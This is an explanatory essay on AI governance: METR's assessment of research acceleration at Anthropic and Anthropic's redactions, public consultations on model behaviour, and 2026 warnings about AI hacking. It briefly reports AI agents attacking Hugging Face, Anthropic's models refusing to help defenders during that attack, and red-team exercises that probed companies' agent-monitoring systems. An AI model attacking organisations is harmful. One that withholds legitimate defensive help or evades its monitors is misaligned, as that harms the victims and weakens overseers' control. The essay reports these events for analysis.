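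Some people doubt that assessors on these terms can hold a company to account. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges the social ties, and it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff. Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what embedded assessors should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

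Even so, outsiders without legal powers have found problems. In two three-week exercises this year, METR staff tried to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies. Someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, took part in the OpenAI exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

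### METR's report on the speed of research at Anthropic

The first big test of this kind of access was the question of how much AI is speeding up AI development, which outsiders could hardly study. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than regulators and other companies expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

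Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

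METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many tests, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

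METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes evidence that could mislead. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the model to train.

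Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including measures of progress in training methods, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

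The company's reason is serious, because a recipe for faster research could speed up every developer and leave less time for safety work. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove. Readers can still examine the index and see fairly good evidence of acceleration, but the omissions make it much harder to assess the 80% figure or any claim about how long the acceleration might continue.

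METR could list what Anthropic had removed and say where it mattered, but it could do little about evidence it never received. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. That division would be useful evidence of whether a company is keeping its safety promises. METR also pointed out that criticising redactions could lead companies to refuse it access in future, which gives any assessor a reason to soften its criticism.

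Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also relayed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. A less drastic option would be to give the unredacted report to a public body that can keep it confidential, and let that body say whether the evidence supports the conclusions. California's SB 53 already provides a similar channel by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

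*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a private second opinion may not be enough. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because everyone agrees on how to keep them, but people don't yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers therefore need to see and debate the evidence before anyone can write a standard. The case for openness is stronger for the methods and results of safety tests than for the details of how Anthropic trains its models, which are more useful to competitors.

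### What the August report had left out

On the same day, METR publicly criticized how Anthropic had described the acceleration three months earlier, in its August risk report. The company had written that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said a speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

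The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But most people would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean comfortably less than 2, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

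This omission is harder to defend than the November redactions. Admitting that the figure might be above two would have revealed almost nothing to competitors about how to speed up their own research. Outsiders learned of the doubt only because an assessor had read both versions and was free to write about the difference.

### Does anyone read these documents?

The August risk report is 186 pages long, and few customers, journalists or legislators will read that much. Bad news can also be hard to find in a report that long. Anthropic disclosed in it that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which made its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks too optimistic.

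The day after publication, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out the gap in a short guide to what had changed. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a 12,000-word post, Mowshowitz began by admitting that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, because this one revealed a lot that Anthropic could have kept quiet. He also noted that the report left hacking out of its main risks, and that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic had not used its power to ask for an outside review.

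A long document can therefore inform the public through a few people who read all of it, provided they are independent and know the subject. The document must also be detailed enough for them to check, since METR could not have criticised the February survey without knowing how Anthropic had counted the answers. Relying on such readers works less well for companies that attract fewer of them, and most people still rely on someone else's summary.

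A short summary by the developer would help, but the August report shows how easily one sentence can leave out the uncertainty behind its claim. The summary should give the range for each important estimate, list what has changed since the last report, and put newly discovered failures on the first page. The developer could then ask its outside assessor to check that page against the full, unredacted document before publishing either.

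## Consulting the public

By the time people read a system card, the developer has already made most of the decisions it describes. A consultation should reach people earlier, while their answers can still change those decisions. Whether the answers have any effect depends on what the organiser asks, whom it asks, and what it promises to do with them.

Public consultations differ in what they ask, whom they ask and what the organiser promises to do with the answers. A company may ask how its chatbot should behave after it has already decided to offer one, but whether to release a model at all is a much bigger question. Customers know the product, but the people most at risk from a hacking tool may never have used it. The organiser can promise to read the answers, to reply with reasons, or to do what people recommend. If it promises nothing, it can publicise the answers it likes and ignore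 the rest.

### Four ways to ask

| Method | Cost | Time | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Low | Days or weeks | People give first reactions, which depend on the wording |
| Written comment on a draft rule | Low to collect, higher to read | Weeks or months | Organisations with staff and money at stake write the most |
| Online statement voting | Low | Days or weeks | Moderators and the first few statements influence what people discuss |
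| Deliberative forum | High | A weekend or longer, plus months of preparation and analysis | People with spare time and an interest in the subject turn up |

Surveys show how common an opinion is, so pollsters use them to measure trust in AI companies. They are less useful for questions that few people have had reason to think about, such as how long security firms should have a model before everyone else. Written comments are better for finding the sentences in a draft that will not work, because lawyers, companies and campaigners read it closely. But the number of comments on each side is a poor guide to public opinion, since one campaign can send thousands.

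In a deliberative forum, a selected sample of the public learns about a question and discusses it before giving its views. One version is the deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same survey before and after the discussion. A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes recommendations.

### How Polis ranks statements

On the website Polis, participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software places people who voted alike close together on a map and divides the map into opinion groups. For each statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees, then multiplies the shares together. Huang, Liao and colleagues explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that this score, the "group-aware consensus", favours statements that every group tends to accept.

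Suppose 1,000 people vote, and the software finds one group of 700 and another of 300. (The statements and numbers here are invented.)

| Statement | Group A (700) | Group B (300) | Total who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should answer every question it can | 672 (96%) | 210 (70%) | 882 | 0.96 × 0.70 = 0.672 |
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 595 (85%) | 270 (90%) | 865 | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 |

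The first statement has 17 more supporters, but the second ranks higher because both groups like it. Group size does not affect the score. If everyone in Group B rejected a statement, it would score zero even with all 700 votes from Group A.

The number of groups affects the score. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups but only 0.59 if there are five, so scores from exercises with different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable.

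The method also protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of each group strongly objects to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the statement scores about 0.90. The results can therefore miss a small minority whose members vote like the rest of their group on most other questions.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to choose between answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to draft an alternative version with 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools could not track race. The organisers also left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial with such people had produced poor data.

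Participants started with 21 example statements and had to vote on 30 before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements after removing or merging duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution alone could not give the model a means of reporting anything. That was a sensible technical reason, but the same limit meant participants could influence how the model answered and very little else about the product.

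Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The cut-off was therefore a score of 0.723, so in the invented example above, the second statement would have been included and the more popular one left out. They chose 95 to make the training more likely to work, and had no theory of how much agreement is enough.

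About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the one with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas tested. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and they did not ask participants what to do when two principles conflict.

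*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the exercise was a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because the scoring stopped the larger opinion group from simply outvoting the smaller one. But the software found just two groups among about a thousand people, so any minority within either group could still be outvoted.

The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it published an entirely new constitution. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who has advised OpenAI on public input, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote this one too, with contributions from the model and a few outside experts but none from the public. Technical difficulty does not explain why Anthropic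 didn't consult the public again, because it had already shown that it could train a model on the public's principles without an obvious loss of ability.

### Meta's community forums

Meta has held forums since 2022, mostly with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The one on chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), a polling firm interviewed 16,344 people to find participants. About a third were interested, and 1,545 took part, or 39% of those invited.

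The participants considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. They talked in small groups on a video platform that moderated the discussion automatically. They also put questions to panels of experts, and then repeated the survey they had taken beforehand. An outside committee had checked the briefing materials. A control group of 1,108 people took the survey both times without attending.

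Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and weighted the results to match each country's population, but weighting by age, gender and education cannot correct for curiosity about AI. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. Members of the control group had also said they were interested in attending, so the comparison helps to show what the weekend changed, but not what uninterested people would have thought.

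Participants left with a better opinion of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain, and by 4 to 5 percentage points in each of the other three countries. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data, by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States. This second change suggests that the briefing was probably not just a sales pitch, even though a reader might suspect it because the first result is convenient for a company that sells AI.

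Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the forum guided the company's notices about the use of AI, its approach to what chatbots remember, and its decision to make AI agents' manner more neutral by default. Participants overwhelmingly supported letting chatbots use past conversations, provided that people know about it. Meta had commercial reasons to build a memory feature anyway, so this is weak evidence that the forum changed anything. An earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, had a clearer result. Meta says it played a direct role in adding "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds.

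Later forums were smaller. In October 2024 Meta consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents. In November 2025 it joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, though less so if the agent had to get approval before finishing. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess.

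These are usable instructions, and outside organisations had vetted the briefing. However, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated four months after the event, repeats the findings without naming any product that changed. Six companies were involved, so it is also harder to say which should have acted.

### OpenAI and its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In August 2025, OpenAI compared it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec, but had a separate AI model rank the same answers according to it.

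OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. This is probably a weaker endorsement than it sounds, because OpenAI seems to have compared the answers in pairs, in which case random guessing would score 50%. The company also acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the ranking model rather than the document.

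Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because someone could use it to target voters individually on a large scale. The company postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported.

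In both cases the participants wanted looser rules than the company did, so a consultation will not necessarily make a developer more cautious. OpenAI had a good reason for refusing tailored political content, since people who judge one answer at a time cannot see what happens when a model writes a million of them. But OpenAI had designed the exercise that way, and a forum that briefed participants on political manipulation could have asked them to weigh that danger.

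OpenAI also acknowledged that it never showed participants its final proposals, so it may have misunderstood their views, and it doubted whether such an automated process would look legitimate. It said it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, which leaves the public with the least influence over the most important rules. In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released data in *CoVal* that connect people's preferences to the reasons behind them, so outside researchers can check how OpenAI interprets what people tell it.

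### Consultations in 2026

During much of 2026, governments and campaigners proposed far more consultations on AI than they held. An Irish parliamentary committee had already recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, one of 85 recommendations described in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. It repeated the recommendation on 9 June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same month, University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* called for a permanent assembly in Britain. That proposal came from an event for organisations with a stake in AI, not from a sample of the public. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants the United Nations to include citizens' deliberations in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

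*FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) announced that about 65 Brussels residents would meet in the autumn, in a citizens' climate assembly, to advise the regional government on responsible digital technology. Its subject is wider than AI and includes the energy and raw materials that digital services need.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll about Colorado's rules for automated decisions, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Deliberation on a specific law is more useful to a legislature than a general discussion of AI. But a random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to show which side most Coloradans favor on a close question.

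Other organisers have tried to consult people on a large scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. Landemore takes this as proof that a worldwide consultation is possible and proposes holding one in three stages. AI models would first collect views and draft a statement within months. People would then discuss the draft online. Local and national assemblies would then feed into a global assembly, which could replace the draft.

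She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, partly because the models are not neutral. *The Economist* compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. Her later stages would correct some of this, but the companies would still control the first draft, and everyone else would have to argue against it. The companies can also reach their own customers more easily than other people.

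The answers to large surveys can also be hard to interpret. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% of participants in its international surveys agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local representatives. Some of them may have great confidence in AI, and others may have a very low opinion of their representatives. The organisers of a deliberative forum could ask participants for their reasons.

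### Why nobody asks the public about a release

None of the three company exercises put a release decision to the public. Meta's criteria practically exclude such decisions, because a topic must affect a whole area of policy, "not just a single product". The nearest government example is from February 2024, when the US Commerce Department gave people 30 days to comment on the risks and benefits of models with published weights. In July it advised against restricting these models for now. However, that consultation was about general policy, and the comments came from people who already followed the subject.

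The need for secrecy is one obstacle to consulting the public. In April 2026, a forum on Claude Mythos Preview would have needed to know what the model could do, but some of the evidence consisted of software flaws that nobody had fixed. A company may also want to hide an unreleased product from competitors. With several hundred participants, somebody would probably leak confidential information.

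Public consultation can also be too slow. Meta held its chatbot forum in October 2023, and Stanford published the results the following April. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, so at that pace the results of a forum on its release might have come out just as rivals were catching up.

The third obstacle is expertise. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires fast work by specialists and sometimes access to dangerous information. It argues that they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and suggests that citizens set limits on emergency action in advance and later review whether officials respected them.

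The same division would work for releases. A forum could discuss how long the public should wait for a model while hospitals repair their software, or whether a company may use a model internally that it considers too dangerous to sell. It wouldn't need to see an exploit or meet a deadline, and developers could apply its answers to many models. At present they write such rules themselves, in their safety frameworks. Secrecy, speed and expertise are therefore poor reasons for leaving the public out of setting the standard, even though they are good reasons not to hold a public vote on each model. Companies also have a simpler reason not to consult the public, since people might reject their plans.

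*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) goes further and proposes that a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, consider how fast frontier AI should advance. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think each company and country would accept a slower pace if it could trust the others to do the same. They think outside assessors cannot provide this assurance while the companies hire them and set the thresholds. An assembly could supply a standard that no competitor had written, but it is much less clear why the American or Chinese government would obey it.

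### Influence without power?

Critics say that consultation makes a company's decisions look legitimate without giving anyone else power over them. The exercises run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta strongly support this criticism, because each company chose the subject and kept the final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, nevertheless describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how AI is used. That is a very large claim for an exercise in which about a thousand people ranked answers and OpenAI decided how to respond.

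But consulting the public can be worthwhile even when participants don't control the outcome. Virtual reality users got a new safety tool, and the public constitution produced a less biased model. Learning what people want is also useful in itself. A company that wants only to learn this should call the process research, because "democratic" suggests that participants have some power to bind the company.

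Government-run citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France suggest that an assembly's influence depends on who makes the final decision. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Both assemblies had a clear question and plenty of time, but Irish voters made the final decision, while the French participants depended on a promise that the president could break. Two cases cannot prove a rule, and opinion in Ireland had been moving for years, but they suggest that a broken promise can leave participants more dissatisfied than a modest one would have.

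*Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, similarly warns, based on experience with government websites in the United States and Singapore, that many people can take part and still have no real influence unless an institution has committed to act.

The evidence on acceptance is thinner. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum rated the weekend at least 8 out of 10 in every country, but these ratings don't show whether the billions of people who did not attend would accept decisions based on a discussion they had probably never heard of.

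### Telling a real consultation from a token one

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, process and results of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can ask any organiser much the same questions, and can answer most of them from public documents.

| What to check | A good sign | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The organiser asks before it has committed itself | The product is already on sale |
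| Options | Participants can reject the whole idea | Every option assumes that it will go ahead |
| Control | Outsiders recruit the participants and vet the briefing | The organiser chooses the examples and the experts |
| Promise | The organiser says beforehand who will reply, and by when | It promises only to listen |
| Reply | It lists what it rejected, with reasons | It mentions only the findings it likes |
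| Result | It did something it would not otherwise have done | Every change suited it anyway |

OpenAI responded well to the public's input, publishing its data and admitting that it had rejected some proposals. But it kept too much control over the consultation, because its own staff chose the prompts and reviewed the results. Meta gave up more control by having Stanford run its forum and publish the findings, although Meta picked the countries.

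The result is the hardest sign to check, because it may take a year or more to appear and the organiser usually writes the only account of it. Meta occasionally updates its account of each forum, which at least lets outsiders compare it with Meta's products. The most convincing entry would describe a profitable feature that Meta had planned to launch but dropped because participants objected.

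## Warning the public about a risk

A warning often requires people to act within weeks on evidence they cannot see, whereas a consultation gives them time to learn about the risk before they answer. Anyone issuing a warning should therefore say what they know, how sure they are, when they expect to know more, whom the danger affects, and what those people can do about it.

Suppose a company's new model can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. The company could warn that there is a 60% to 80% chance (the numbers here are invented) that such a tool will become freely available within a year. It could add that this affects anyone with a phone or computer, that people should turn on automatic updates today, and that it will report again on a named date. People could act on that warning and check a year later whether it was right. A warning that "AI could soon cause severe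 disruption" would give them only a vague idea of the risk, without telling them who is affected, what to do or when to expect more information.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a study of 1,200 Americans, done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Fear and a credible message made people think the danger was greater, but their support for regulation seemed to depend even more on hearing that the regulation would work. Speakers are often tempted to leave out the remedy because alarm gets attention without it.

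### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Many scientists and officials worry that if they admit uncertainty, people will think them incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one text, some people read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

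The table shows the combined results of the four online experiments. Each number is the difference from the group that saw no uncertainty, divided by the typical spread of people's answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What people judged | Range in numbers | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
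| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A numerical range therefore barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague sentence reduced it somewhat. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but people did not notice any uncertainty either. The width of the range made surprisingly little difference, so a speaker whose range is very wide should explain what that means. People reacted similarly when the subject was immigration, whatever their existing views. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

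Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results with Covid-19 figures and 10,519 people. These results are averages, and individual reactions vary. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it to mean the opposite.

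These experiments all used figures about the past or present, and the BBC's readers already thought well of the statisticians. AI warnings are mostly about the future and often come from companies that people distrust. The results therefore apply best to things a developer has measured, such as the share of reported flaws that turned out to be real. They also suggest that Anthropic would have lost little trust by publishing a range for its research speed-up in August, when it wrote "not yet by a factor of 2".

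### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. It argued that dramatic predictions draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions and misinformation.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

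One result suggested that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second of the three experiments, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. Legislatures and funders might behave differently because they have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as an open question and cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the distraction argument in policy either,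 since attention to present harms had held steady or grown. So a developer with good evidence of a severe danger has little reason to keep quiet about it for fear of distracting people from present harms.

### Which messages persuade people?

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans three articles about severe dangers from AI and questioned them before and after reading. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The loss of confidence in testing is awkward for developers, who often warn of a danger and offer their own tests as the protection. The results for readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. In the main experiment, with 718 other people, describing AI in human terms made little difference.

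A live event can apparently shift opinions substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers build it unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But they had chosen to attend, and half of them had put the risk at 50% or more before the event.

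Campaigners have tested which messages make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about human extinction did worst.

The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who rated a script as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which most participants had never heard of, and was much more persuasive.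 Engagious gives no figures and changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, it makes sense that people who distrust an industry's leaders would be more persuaded by a real event than by those leaders' warnings.

Both groups of researchers tested what persuades people rather than what informs them. A developer can use such tests to find out what people misunderstand, but should not use them to choose which dangers to mention, because a message about jobs would score well even if the danger to jobs were small.

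### Three warnings from 2026

The table compares three warnings about AI and hacking. It draws on Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| | Anthropic, 7 April | Five Eyes agencies, 22 June | More than 100 companies, August |
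|---|---|---|---|
| How sure they were | The fallout "could be severe"; no probability | "Not years, it is months"; no probability | Only months to prepare; no probability |
| What the audience could check | Examples of repaired flaws at once, others after repair | Nothing in the statement | Attacks already in the news, but not the forecast |
| What the audience could do | Partners could search their code; recommendations for others would follow | Five steps for organisations | Fix the worst weaknesses and buy safer products |
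| When more would be known | Within 90 days | No date | No date |

Anthropic gave outsiders the most information to check. It described flaws that maintainers had already repaired in three widely used programs, including one in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had missed five million times. For many other flaws, it published hashes so that it could later prove what it had known. It had promised to report back and did so after 45 days. That May update included the practical advice missing from the main announcement, such as repairing software faster and keeping detailed logs.

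The warning quickly reached financial officials and banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that on the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks so that the banks would know about the risk and protect their systems. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning one.

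Officials also made it harder to tell who would decide when the danger had passed. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had described the restriction as its own plan, which would last until it had better safeguards.

Sceptics objected that they could not test the model. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that it scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, up from its predecessor's 66.6%, and called this solid incremental progress. The same figures also mean that the model failed about half as often as its predecessor, which sounds more dramatic. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that things were probably not as bad as Anthropic made out, but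 admitted how much he did not know. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that many smaller models were just as capable, but later measurements of Mythos's ability to exploit flaws do not support this claim.

The Five Eyes statement was weaker as a forecast than as advice, because the agencies did not make clear what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took them to mean that the public would have broad access to advanced hacking tools within the year. The agencies might have meant only that the models would exceed industry's expectations. OpenAI's announcement in September that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold would confirm the second forecast much more clearly than the first.

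The agencies' advice was good because following it would have made an organisation safer even if the forecast had turned out to be wrong. They told organisations to cut unnecessary connections, repair flaws faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that none of this was new.

The August letter was more specific about who should do what. Its signatories, who included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, asked governments to fund defence and share intelligence. They also asked leading AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money, training and practical help. This request mattered because Anthropic's models had refused to help Hugging Face during the attack a month earlier. Two of the companies they were asking had signed the letter and could have promised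 this help themselves, but Axios noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments.

By August, people had heard three times in five months that time was short. Each speaker may have been right, but nobody had said what event would show whether the danger had arrived. If such warnings continue, people may reasonably start to ignore them.

### Are such warnings advertising?

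Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Claude Mythos. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes his version of the pitch, which ended "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The $100 million was actually the value of credits that Anthropic was giving away, though it planned to charge for the model afterwards. Altman's company competes with Anthropic, and by September it was restricting Astra's most advanced hacking features.

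*Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes a more general argument from Newport. He thinks companies that really feared a catastrophe would stop working towards it and lobby to make others stop. Since they carry on, they may be issuing warnings to make their technology look powerful before they sell shares, or to attract engineers who worry about catastrophe. But a company might sincerely expect its rivals to build the technology anyway and think it safer to stay in front. The argument also applies less to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic was warning about a period in which attackers might outpace repairs, and restricting access is a reasonable response to that danger.

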